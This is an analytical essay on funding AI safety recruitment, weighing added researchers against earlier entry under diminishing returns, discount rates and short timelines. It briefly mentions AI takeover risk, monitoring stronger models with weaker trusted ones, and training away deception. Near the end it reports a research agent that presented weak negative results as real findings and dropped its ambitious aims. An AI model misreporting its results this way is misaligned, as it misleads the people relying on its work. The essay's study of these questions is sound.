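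With Hazem's 5% and a 10% risk of catastrophe, an extra research year lowers the risk by about 1 in 500,000 in the three-year case and 1 in 4.5 million in the ten-year case. Hazem says that nobody has measured the 5%, and that whether the whole field reduces the risk by 0.03 or 3 percentage points depends almost entirely on this assumption. The ratio of 8.7 between the two cases barely depends on it, because the same percentage applies to both. A funder can therefore be very unsure how much good a research year does and still have a view on when it does more.

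The ratio depends on how fast the field grows. If the field stayed at 1,000 people, the ratio would be 3.3, and if it grew by 50% a year, the ratio would be about 24. The ratio also depends on how much earlier research still helps. If the field has already completed 5,000 useful research years, the totals become about 8,800 and 38,000, and the ratio falls to 4.3. The 5,000 is a round number and may be too high. Steady growth from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to just over a thousand in 2025 would add up to only about 3,000 research years, and some work on older systems is surely out of date.

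With constant output, each research year is worth 8.7 times as much in the three-year case as in the ten-year case. Owen's fellowship gains two research years in either case, so it is also worth 8.7 times as much. Ruth's course gains three research years instead of ten, so it is worth 2.6 times as much. Shorter timelines can therefore make even an added researcher more valuable. Diminishing returns don't change how Owen compares with Ruth once the cut-off is fixed, because a year of his work is worth the same as a year of hers.

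But the case for funding either of them changes. Owen's fellowship costs $25,000 per research year. A funder who would pay at most $10,000 for a research year with ten years left would turn the fellowship down. With three years left, the same funder should be willing to pay up to $87,000, or $43,000 if past research counts too.

### When recruits bring in other recruits

Two readers of Ord's essay disagreed about whether diminishing returns favour early work. One argued that if the field is growing, people who work sooner do a larger fraction of the total. The other answered that people who solve the easy problems leave harder ones for everyone else, so the two effects should cancel out.

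Whether a research year is worth more when less time remains depends on the comparison. Suppose returns are logarithmic in the total number of research years the field completes by the cut-off. If the cut-off is ten years away, a year of work in 2027 is worth no more than a year in 2033. But if the cut-off might come in either three years or ten, a research year is worth more in the three-year case because it is a larger fraction of the total.

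The reader who thought the effects would cancel made an exception for fields where the amount of work people do depends on how much has already been done. Working sooner in such a field moves the whole field forward. This reader didn't think AI safety grew that way, but Ord's argument about growth suggests that it partly does, since researchers mentor newcomers and found organisations that hire them.

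The calculation above assumes that the field would grow by 25% a year regardless of who joins it. Suppose instead that it grows because each researcher brings in a new one every four years, on average. Adding Ruth then makes the field 0.1% larger in every later year. If Owen starts early, then by the time he would otherwise have started, the field has gained, on average, a little over half a researcher besides him. The table shows what Ruth and Owen each add under both assumptions, counting the people they bring in.

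| | Research years gained, cut-off in 3 years | Research years gained, cut-off in 10 years | Value in the 3-year case relative to the 10-year case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, field grows regardless | 3 | 10 | 2.6 |
| Owen, field grows regardless | 2 | 2 | 8.7 |
| Ruth, recruits bring in others | 3.8 | 33 | 1.0 |
| Owen, recruits bring in others | 2.8 | 13 | 1.8 |

If recruits cause all the growth, Ruth is equally valuable in both cases, because she adds 0.1% to the field's total either way. Owen is still worth more when the cut-off is near, but the advantage is much smaller. If 5,000 past research years count as well, the advantage disappears and the ratio falls to 0.9.

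This is an extreme assumption. Newcomers don't train anyone in their first year, and much of the field's growth probably comes from news about AI and from funders, which one more researcher hardly affects. If experienced supervisors are as scarce as the MATS interviews suggest, a recruit who can soon supervise others might come close to the lower half of the table, but most recruits would be closer to the upper half.

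### Forethought's case for longer timelines

People who work on AI safety sometimes argue that they should focus on scenarios in which AI arrives soon, because fewer people are preparing for them and the danger is greater. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note from January 2026, disputes this. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines *leverage* as how much good someone can expect to do if a given scenario happens, regardless of how likely that scenario is.

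The note separates two ways of doing good. *Takeover impact* comes from making AI less likely to seize control of the world. Its size is the reduction in that risk multiplied by how good the future would be without an AI takeover. *Trajectory impact* comes from improving a future in which AI has not taken over, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Its size is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

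Lowering the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point is more valuable in some scenarios than in others. If people avoid a takeover in 2027 only to fall under a permanent dictatorship, they have gained much less than if a good future followed. People who argue for concentrating on short timelines usually consider how much someone can reduce the risk, but not how good the future would be if a takeover were avoided.

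Mia and Will, two contributors to the note, estimated the value of the future without a takeover in each scenario by multiplying the probabilities of getting past four obstacles, each conditional on getting past the earlier ones. Mia's estimate comes first in each cell of the table.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
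| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who disagree | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as the note gives it | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Mia and Will both put 2035 highest. In 2027, very fast progress could let one company or government overpower everyone else before institutions react. By 2045 institutions would be better prepared, but Mia and Will think China would be much more likely to lead, which they think would make extreme concentration of power more likely. Mia's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which narrows the gap between 2035 and 2045 without changing their order.

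Mia's value for 2035 is 29% higher than her value for 2027, and Will's is 54% higher. So someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to reduce it by more than about 1.3 points (on Mia's values) or 1.5 points (on Will's) in the 2027 scenario to have more leverage there.

Forethought gives reasons on both sides of whether the safety community could reduce more risk if it had more time, but doesn't estimate the answer. With more time, the community can accumulate money, people and knowledge. Forethought puts the past growth of effective altruism, a wider movement that tries to do as much good as possible, at 10% to 25% a year, and considers it plausible that a similar pace will continue. Slower progress could also allow a period in which safety organisations put large numbers of AI researchers to work. But governments and companies will also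 have had longer to notice the danger, so there may be less risk left for the safety community to remove.

The note recommends that different people focus on different scenarios. It says that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start work at once can plausibly do enough extra good in 2027 to make up for the less valuable future. Funders should focus closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well with so little time to train people. Those trying to improve the future beyond avoiding takeover should tentatively focus on 2045, since the world is more likely to survive until they can succeed.

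The probabilities are weak evidence. Mia calls many of hers "illegible guesses", Will is particularly unsure of his figures for the last obstacle, and Mia's value for 2027 is nearly five times his. They had expected the future to look best on longer timelines, and they say that if they had made the estimates on a different day, the shortest timelines could easily have come first. They think it is more important to consider the value of the future than to adopt their figures.

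Even taken at face value, a difference of 29% to 54% is small compared with the effect of diminishing returns. The next table combines both with ramp-up, using Hazem's multipliers and applying Will's larger figure to the three-year and ten-year cases. Those cases don't match Forethought's dates exactly, so the last row is only a rough guide. The table assumes that the field grows at the same rate whoever joins.

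| Value in the 3-year case relative to the 10-year case | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns, constant output | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| With ramp-up as well | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| With 5,000 past research years as well | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| With Will's estimate of the future's value as well | 0.5 | 1.8 |

In the last row, Ruth is worth about half as much in the three-year case as in the ten-year case, while Owen is worth nearly twice as much. Short timelines can therefore affect the value of a course that adds people differently from the value of a fellowship that speeds them up. Forethought makes a similar distinction when it rates outreach to school and college students as much less valuable if the date is 2027. Owen is further along than a student who is new to the subject, but he isn't yet one of the experienced people the note has in mind.

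The case for concentrating on short timelines also depends on the work he does. It is weaker if he joins a team trying to prevent AI-enabled coups, because the team's results count as trajectory impact. The note leaves open whether such work achieves more or less when there is more time. The safety community would probably understand the problem better in 2045, but it has closer connections to the leading AI companies now than it would to a government project or to companies in China.

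### Whether a short-timeline world can be helped

All the ratios above assume that research can still do some good in three years. Logarithmic returns imply this, because they make the doubling from 2,000 to 4,000 research years as useful as the one from 16,000 to 32,000. The assumption may be badly wrong. If making advanced AI safe requires at least 10,000 research years, a field that completes 3,800 before the cut-off will fail with or without Owen. His two years are then worth nothing in the three-year case, however few other researchers there are.

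The advantage of short timelines can disappear even if a recruiter isn't certain of this. If the required amount of research is eight times as likely to lie between 16,000 and 32,000 research years as between 2,000 and 4,000, a single year is equally valuable in both ranges. If the higher range is more than eight times as likely, the year is worth more when the field has longer to work.

Returns might also increase for a while. Another reader, replying to the commenter whose idea Hazem borrowed, pointed out that an organisation may achieve something that none of its members could alone. In that case, an extra researcher is more useful to a field that is almost large enough than to one that is far too small.

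Research may help even if little time remains, partly because some of it needs no breakthrough. Forethought thinks that detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable on short timelines, and that the leading companies are more likely to adopt new safety methods while people who care about safety work there. But it also expects faster progress to weaken the main methods for preventing an AI takeover, which use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones. If those methods stop working when capabilities rise quickly, more researchers may not be able to fix them in time.

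Research could also do harm. One reader of Hazem's article believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Hazem suggested allowing for this by assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of staff lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which would reduce the expected benefit by a fifth. The reader wasn't sure about the numbers and thought it more important for newcomers to understand how safety work had done harm and how they would avoid repeating it. If Owen's work would be harmful, a year of it would do more damage in a small field, for the same reason that a year of good research is more valuable there.

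A recruiter has to decide about Ruth and Owen without knowing when the cut-off will come. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it will come in three years and an 80% chance that it will come in ten. With logarithmic returns, constant output and a field that grows regardless, the three-year case accounts for more than two thirds of the expected value of Owen's fellowship and about 40% of the expected value of Ruth's course. Both lose that value if research can't help in the three-year case, so someone who recommends bringing people forward because time is short needs to explain what those people could achieve in three years.

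## Published models and their discount rates

A funder who doesn't know the cut-off date can try to put every effect of timing into one number. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does safety research and helps people enter the field, did this in 2023 in the cost-effectiveness models it commissioned of seven programmes for students and researchers. CAIS used a *research discount rate* of 20%, meaning that a research year loses 20% of its value if it starts next year instead of today.

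Neither CAIS nor anyone else appears to have published updated results since then. The rankings are therefore out of date, and CAIS has discontinued at least one of the programmes. The 20% discount rate still matters, because a rate that high makes earlier entry look much better than an undiscounted count does.

### How the models count research

The models measure benefits in *quality-adjusted research years*. One is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist at peak productivity whose ability is average for the machine learning community. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI models resistant to inputs designed to fool them.

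Other work counts for more or less. CAIS gave an hour of a professor's time the same weight as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or doctoral student's time a tenth of the weight. Research on trojans, which are harmful behaviours that someone has hidden in a model, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness. The total for one participant is:

research years = role × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (time on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

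The benefit of a programme is this total with the programme minus the total without it, added up over all participants.

CAIS gives a simple example in which a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, starting in two years and working until year 60. The programme leads those who become scientists to study adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Before any discounting, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years, so the programme adds 11.6, or 58 per million dollars.

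Every student in this example resembles Ruth, because none would have done relevant research otherwise. CAIS specified two curves for how relevant a participant's research would be at each date, one with the programme and one without it. The formula has no separate term for how much sooner a programme makes someone enter. Ruth's curves would stay apart for her whole career, while Owen's would meet after two years. The models can therefore represent someone who enters earlier because of a programme, but only if the user draws curves that meet.

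CAIS assumed that researchers who entered a competition on detecting trojans would shift 2% of their later research to that topic for many years. This is closer to adding a small fraction of a researcher than to bringing anyone's entry forward. In the CAIS comparison closest to Owen's case, a funder spends $500,000 on a scientist who then works on trojans for one year instead of on something irrelevant. The benefit lasts only while the funding does, and CAIS values that year at 84 quality-adjusted research years, mostly because it assumes a scientist ten times as able as average and a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness.

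### Where the 20% comes from

CAIS observed that new subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially. One more researcher matters more among three than among 300, and early researchers can influence the subfield's direction. CAIS guessed that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, would have 20% more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. It also considered a 30% discount rate plausible, and said shorter timelines would raise the rate too.

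CAIS acknowledged that others might prefer later research, since the most useful safety work may need more advanced models and better concepts. Ord calls this effect nearsightedness. CAIS replied that existing language models already show forms of deception, and that tests for dangerous behaviour should stay useful even if the design of AI changes.

At a 20% annual discount rate, compounded, a research year eight years from now is worth 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, of one today, so about six of them equal one research year now. CAIS chose eight years because an undergraduate about to start their third year would finish a doctorate around then. If research instead became 20% *more* valuable with each year of delay, 0.23 of a research year eight years from now would match one today. Relative to work done today, work done in eight years is about 26 times more valuable under this assumption than under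 CAIS's.

A change that large can reverse the ranking of programmes. The table gives CAIS's results at the 20% rate.

| Programme | Participants | Cost | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a major conference | Professionals | $5,200 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | Professionals | $110,000 | 3,300 |
| Trojan detection competition | Professionals | $65,000 | 390 |
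| Undergraduate research stipends | Students | $50,000 | 340 |
| Group at a top university | Students | $350,000 | 140 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | Students | $330,000 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme | High school students | $9,000,000 | 4.7 |

All three professional programmes rank above all four student programmes, and a higher discount rate would widen the gap. At very low rates, the undergraduate stipends rank first overall. The university group includes some doctoral students, who will produce research sooner, so it ranks first among the student programmes when the rate is very high and joint last when it is very low. The Atlas Fellowship has the youngest participants and loses the most value at a high rate. The order of the professional programmes does not change with the rate, because all three affect research that starts immediately.

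These results are weak evidence about the programmes themselves. CAIS described most of its inputs as first guesses and showed that switching between two plausible views about which topics are relevant could change a programme's value a thousandfold. Its result for the social event is roughly half a quality-adjusted research year per attendee, where an attendee is anyone who stayed for more than five minutes.

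Discounting narrows the gap between adding a researcher to the field and bringing forward the entry of one who would have joined anyway. In CAIS's simple example, a 20% discount rate cuts the programme's benefit from 58 research years per million dollars to 2.9. If the ten students would have turned to safety research anyway, but two years later, the programme gains 2 research years per million dollars without discounting, which is 3% of the benefit of adding them to the field. With the 20% rate it gains 1.0, or 36%. The percentage rises because discounting reduces the value of earlier entry but removes nearly all the value of the distant years that only an added researcher supplies.

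Discounting has a smaller effect when the cut-off is close, because there are fewer distant years to discount. With ten years left and constant output, a 20% rate raises Owen's share of Ruth's contribution from 20% to 40%. With five years left, it raises the share from 40% to 54%.

### The AI Safety Camp estimate

In an online exchange about AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams with a mentor, CAIS's rate was applied to a delay in starting work. Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, commissioned by the camp's organisers, estimated that 5% to 10% of participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. It put the likely cost at $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher.

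Holton, who led the assessment, compared this with CAIS's results by assuming that each new researcher would supply ten discounted, quality-adjusted research years. At $30,000 per researcher, that is 333 research years per million dollars. A commenter pointed out that ten discounted years per researcher is impossible at a 20% discount rate, under which even an endless career is worth only five years of research done today. Ten years of work are worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, or 4.46 years.

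The commenter also noted that CAIS gives engineers a tenth of a scientist's weight. They therefore counted only the half of new researchers they assumed would become scientists, which lowered the estimate to about 75 research years per million dollars. They added that the true figure would be lower because newcomers take time to enter the field, and that a three-year delay would halve it.

That halving comes from moving the whole career three years later. The person still works for ten years, but each year is worth 0.8³, or 51%, of what it was, and the total falls from 4.46 to 2.29. If the cut-off is ten years away, however, the person works for only seven years, the total is 2.02 and the loss is 55%.

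| Research discount rate | Ten years, starting now | Starting three years later, same length | Starting three years later, same end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 4.46 | 2.29 | 2.02 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

At a 20% discount rate, the two ways of handling the delay give similar answers, because the three extra years at the end are together worth only 0.26 of a research year today. With no discounting, the choice matters much more, because a delay that shortens the career removes 30% of its value, while one that only moves the career later removes none.

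The delay in the exchange is the time between the camp and the start of a participant's research career. The same arithmetic can be used to value a programme that removes a delay. If the cut-off is ten years away, bringing a researcher's entry forward by three years gains 2.44 discounted research years, compared with 4.46 for adding a researcher.

The estimate of 75 doesn't include the value of bringing people's entry forward. In Arb Research's survey, 4 of 24 respondents said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Another 8 said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If each nudge brought someone's entry forward by one year (an invented figure), then with ten years left and no discounting, those 8 people would add 8 research years to the 40 from the 4 added researchers. At CAIS's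 discount rate, they would add 8 to about 18, so leaving them out would miss nearly a third of the total. Only 24 of 249 participants responded to the survey, too few to tell how common such nudges were.

### Whether field growth justifies the rate

CAIS's interpretability example is about founding a subfield. Suppose a subfield has 300 researchers and would have had 360 if someone had founded it a year earlier. The founder's delay has then lost the subfield 60 research years in this year alone. A 301st member who joins a year late causes no comparable loss. The founder's delay may have lost AI safety as a whole less than 60 research years, since some of the missing researchers are probably working on other safety problems.

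The AI safety field is well past its founding. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 1,100 full-time staff, of whom about 600 do technical work, and estimates that the technical staff is growing by 21% a year. Adding one person to a field of 1,100 increases its size by less than 0.1%. Several readers thought the count was too low because it covers only organisations known for AI safety work and misses many academics. If they are right, one entrant increases the field's size by an even smaller percentage.

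Growth can still justify a discount for an ordinary researcher if it comes from researchers bringing in others. In the earlier case, each researcher brings in a new one every four years, and the cut-off is three years away. One research year now leads to another 0.25 next year and 0.31 the year after, for a total of 1.56. For a research year that starts next year, the total is 1.25, and for one in the final year it is 1. Each total is 20% lower than the one before, so CAIS's rate would be exactly right for a field that grows by 25% a year entirely because its members bring in others.

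Kidd's figure of 25% for working researchers doesn't show who causes the growth. With 21% growth, the same calculation gives a discount rate of 17%. If researchers cause only a fifth of that growth, the rate is about 4%. A rate of 30% would require 43% growth, all of it caused by the field's members. Owen is unlikely to bring in many people in his first two years, so a rate at the low end seems more reasonable for him than for an experienced researcher who can mentor others immediately.

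A constant rate fits governance work less well. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* finds that the number of non-technical staff grew roughly linearly from 2010 to 2025, although growth seems to have picked up around 2023. If a field adds the same number of people each year, its percentage growth falls over time, and so does any discount rate based on that growth.

CAIS's other reason for discounting, that work matters more when few people are doing it, applies only to some kinds of work. It doesn't justify a discount when only the field's total work by the cut-off matters. It can justify one for work that has to happen in a particular year, such as testing that year's new models before companies release them, because an extra tester is more useful when there are few testers. But later models may be more dangerous, which may make testing them more important. If the danger grows faster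 than the number of testers, the discount rate for this work should be negative.

### Adding the chance that the cut-off has passed

CAIS mentioned timelines only in passing, but for someone with short timelines they can outweigh everything else in the discount rate. If there is an 18% chance that the cut-off will arrive in the next year, a year of research that starts a year from now keeps 82% of its value on average. If field growth removes 4% of what is left, 79% remains, so the combined discount rate is 21% a year.

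The table repeats this calculation for the three yearly chances used earlier to illustrate a constant hazard, with the field growing by 21% a year. The figures in brackets give Owen's contribution as a fraction of Ruth's if both have constant output and only the discount limits how much their later work counts.

| Yearly chance that the cut-off arrives | Researchers cause a fifth of the field's growth | Researchers cause all of it |
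|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% (17%) | 21% (38%) |
| 18% | 21% (38%) | 32% (54%) |
| 50% | 52% (77%) | 59% (83%) |

Two funders could therefore agree on a rate of about 20% for different reasons. One expects the cut-off to be far away but thinks researchers bring in most of their successors. The other thinks researchers bring in few people but that there is a 50% chance the cut-off will arrive within about three and a half years. Both would put the same value on Owen's two years relative to Ruth's career. But the first should pay extra for someone who will soon mentor others, while the second has little reason to. If the first funder adopted the second's timelines, the first funder's rate should rise to 32%.

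A model can combine these effects as long as it counts each one only once. Suppose a funder's 20% rate already allows for a 10% yearly chance that the cut-off arrives, and the funder then multiplies the value of each future year by the chance that the cut-off is still ahead. This counts the cut-off twice and raises the effective rate to 28%. Ruth's contribution falls from 5 discounted research years to 3.6, while Owen's falls only from 1.8 to 1.7. Owen's contribution therefore rises from 36% to 48% of Ruth's, which makes a fellowship that speeds people up look better than it should.

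The AI Safety Camp calculation has the same problem if its ten years represent the time left before the cut-off and its 20% discount rate also allows for short timelines. Similarly, a funder would count field growth twice by crediting a programme with the people its alumni later recruit and also discounting later research because early researchers bring in others.

The safest method is to leave timelines out of the discount rate and account for them with the probability that the cut-off is still ahead at each date, as in the earlier formula for expected gains. The rate then covers only field growth and the usefulness of later knowledge. Those two effects work in opposite directions, so the rate for a typical newcomer could reasonably be close to zero.

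### Measures that treat time differently

Hazem's career calculator has no research discount rate, so every year of research before AGI arrives counts the same except for differences in the researcher's experience. The default graduate contributes 1.7 adjusted research years, out of a field total of about 15,000. The calculator values that contribution at $13.6 million in donations to the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. To do as much good by giving, the graduate would have to donate about $5.1 million a year until AGI arrives.

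If the value is proportional to adjusted research years, the 44% gain from starting a year sooner is worth about $6 million. Using a 0.38% risk of AI catastrophe instead of the default 0.75% would halve the dollar figure but leave the 44% unchanged. Adding CAIS's 20% discount would raise the 44% to about 60%. However, the calculator already accounts for timelines by stopping its count when AGI arrives, so adding the discount would be appropriate only if the 20% didn't also account for them.

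80,000 Hours once tried to value earlier entry directly. The *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review* reports that donors and researchers typically thought getting someone into certain senior positions one to three years sooner was worth over $1 million in additional donations. This opinion concerned only the value of a speed-up, not whether 80,000 Hours had caused one.

80,000 Hours later found problems with both parts of its evaluation. It admits in *Our mistakes* that it had not properly allowed for the career capital (skills, contacts and credentials that make later work more effective) people would have gained in the meantime. It had also claimed too much credit. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Coefficient Giving, asked some of the people involved more detailed questions about what they would have done otherwise, and estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's impact by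 a factor of two.

In 2019, 80,000 Hours adopted a measure called "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years". It discounts for time, adjusts for impact and uses a year at the peak of someone's career as its unit, much as CAIS does. But the results took hundreds of hours to produce and arrived years late. Staff members often rated the same case differently, and the case studies behind the ratings are confidential, so an outsider can't convert these peak years into CAIS's research years or check how much of the total came from speeding people up.

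The caveat about career capital applies to Owen, who interrupts his doctorate. Suppose that finishing it would make him 25% more productive for the rest of his career. If the cut-off is ten years away, he could start now and do ten years of research, or finish first and do eight years worth 1.25 each, which also comes to ten, so the fellowship adds nothing. If the cut-off is five years away, starting now gives 5 research years instead of 3.75. The fellowship then adds 1.25 research years, compared with two if the productivity gain is ignored.

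With ten years left and CAIS's 20% discount rate, the fellowship gains 1.1 discounted research years after allowing for the lost training, or 1.8 if the funder ignores that loss. Ignoring career capital is therefore most misleading when timelines are long and the discount rate is low.

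## How AI doing research changes the value of an earlier start

The calculations so far assume that a researcher's skills keep their value until the cut-off date. AI systems can now do some safety research, and people in the field disagree about what this means for someone just starting.

Bergal (2026) argued in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that recruiting and training people for the field is still extremely valuable. Bergal works on the team at Coefficient Giving that funds such programmes. One commenter thought it might already be too late for many recruits, guessing that half the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year will "forever lag behind frontier AI systems in AI research ability". The commenter expected AI to match top experts at virtually everything in 2028, and would already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment.

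One reply was that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand what is happening with AI and what is at stake, and very little through their research. Another was that recruitment programmes attract very able people who will use AI to improve their skills, so these recruits may not need five years of research experience to be useful.

The commenter agreed that the prediction applies much less to policy and communications, and that five years isn't necessary. But they expected that people would soon need some minimum knowledge of AI safety to be worth employing, because the job would be managing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), which another agent could also do. They also thought that newcomers who can't contribute to research would struggle to find mentors and collaborators, even if they eventually wanted to do something other than research.

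The 50% is a guess, and its effect on the value of Owen's fellowship depends on how newcomers fall behind. AI might end human research altogether, make every researcher more productive, or replace beginners while experienced people remain useful.

### If AI takes over safety research

Suppose the outcome can still be influenced for ten years, but AI takes over all safety research in three. The cut-off date is then three years away instead of ten, so Ruth's course gains 3 research years instead of 10. Owen's fellowship still gains 2, which is two thirds of Ruth's gain instead of a fifth.

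Because of diminishing returns, a research year is 8.7 times as valuable with three years left as with ten, provided nothing useful follows the field's first 3,800 research years. But if AI then does the equivalent of another 29,000 research years, the total is about the same as after ten years of human research, and each of Owen's years is worth no more than it would be with ten years left. If AI does more than that, his years are worth less. A recruiter who expects an early cut-off therefore needs to know whether the cause is a company finalizing its safeguards early, which would leave research scarce, or AI taking over the work, which may make it plentiful.

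Some of the best evidence that AI could take over part of this work comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which used the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers. The agents' task was to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five public benchmarks. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour or training on the benchmarks, and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

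For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also tried a version of the system on an early version of Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the early version came close to the released model's scores on the same ten behaviours, though those behaviours leave out much of what makes a model safe.

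For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They covered seven of the behaviours, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the people earned $150 an hour.

The comparison favours the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while each person had to submit an idea without testing it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest, and suggest that people build the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find. The agents also worked only on behaviours that someone had already defined and learned to measure. If Owen planned to spend his two extra years on that kind of problem, AI might well take it over before he finished. The study is much weaker evidence about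 problems that nobody yet knows how to measure.

### If AI makes each researcher more productive

AI could instead help researchers do more. Suppose the cut-off is three years away and Owen can start now or a year from now. He produces 0.3 of an average researcher's output in each of his first two years of work and 0.7 in his third. AI multiplies everyone's output by 1 in the first calendar year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. These multipliers are invented.

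If Owen starts now, he produces 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4, or 3.7 adjusted research years. If he starts a year later, he produces 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 4, or 1.8. Starting now therefore adds 1.9, compared with 0.7 if AI has no effect. Most of the gain, 1.6, comes in the third year, when his extra experience makes him more productive and AI multiplies the difference by four.

However, AI may not help beginners and experienced people equally. The table shows how much this matters. Ruth contributes the same amount as Owen does if he starts now.

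| Effect of AI | Output if Owen starts now | Output if he starts a year later | Gain from starting sooner | Gain as a share of Ruth's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 54% |
| Multiplies everyone's output | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 51% |
| Multiplies everyone's output and lets beginners work at 0.7 immediately | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 14% |
| Multiplies output only after two years' experience | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 82% |

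If newcomers learn much faster with AI tools, as the reply to the commenter suggests, that is a good reason to recruit Ruth, but it weakens the case for hurrying Owen. If a beginner can work almost immediately like someone with two years' experience, Owen loses only the first year by arriving a year late, and AI helps least in that year. The fellowship looks most valuable if AI mainly helps people who are already skilled.

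Even then, the good Owen does may not rise in proportion to his output. With the same multipliers, a field of 1,000 people that grows by 25% a year would do the equivalent of 9,750 research years in three years, compared with about 3,800 without AI. If returns are logarithmic, each adjusted research year is worth about 39% as much. When AI multiplies everyone's output equally, this almost cancels the rise in Owen's gain from 0.7 to 1.9, so his earlier start is worth about 6% more than without AI.

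Nobody has measured these multipliers for safety researchers. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic is probably the closest figure. If that applied to Owen's output in all three years, starting a year sooner would gain 1.2 adjusted research years. But the estimate is about progress in AI capabilities at one company, and Owen might work on something that AI speeds up much less.

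OpenAI said in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention this. They also ran an experiment that helps show where a person might still be needed.

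In one test, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments, and was told to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The people who had written the original papers reviewed the results and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

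The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed research directions much like those in the original papers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats and kept the same approach. GPT-5.6 Sol, working with different software on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

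Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, which may do better. For now, their results suggest that AI can multiply the output of someone who chooses good questions and notices when an approach has failed. The experiment couldn't show by how much, because nobody worked alongside the agents. It also didn't show that a newcomer would have the judgement the agents lacked.

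### If only experienced people stay useful

Many newcomers start by running other people's experiments, which is close to what the agents already did well. Employers might therefore stop needing beginners while still needing people who can direct the work.

Suppose that from January 2029, AI can do everything except the work of people with at least two years' experience, and that the cut-off comes in January 2032. If Owen starts in January 2027, he has two years' experience just in time. With Hazem's multipliers and no further help from AI, he produces 2.8 adjusted research years before the cut-off. If he starts a year later, he produces 0.3 in 2028 and none after that. Starting a year earlier therefore gains 2.5 adjusted research years, or 89% of what Ruth would add by entering in January 2027. Without the experience requirement, it would gain 0.8, or 29%.

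The earlier start is worth this much only because it gets Owen past the threshold. If one year's experience is enough, he qualifies either way and gains the usual 0.8. If he needs three years, he doesn't qualify either way and gains only 0.3 from an extra year as a novice. Someone who thinks all three requirements are equally likely should expect him to gain 1.2, which is 58% of Ruth's expected contribution.

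A recruiter who believes in such a threshold should therefore look for people who could cross it given a few more months. Someone like Owen, who has research experience from his doctorate, may be able to. The commenter would put less effort into the early stages of recruitment because a first-year undergraduate probably couldn't cross the threshold in that time.

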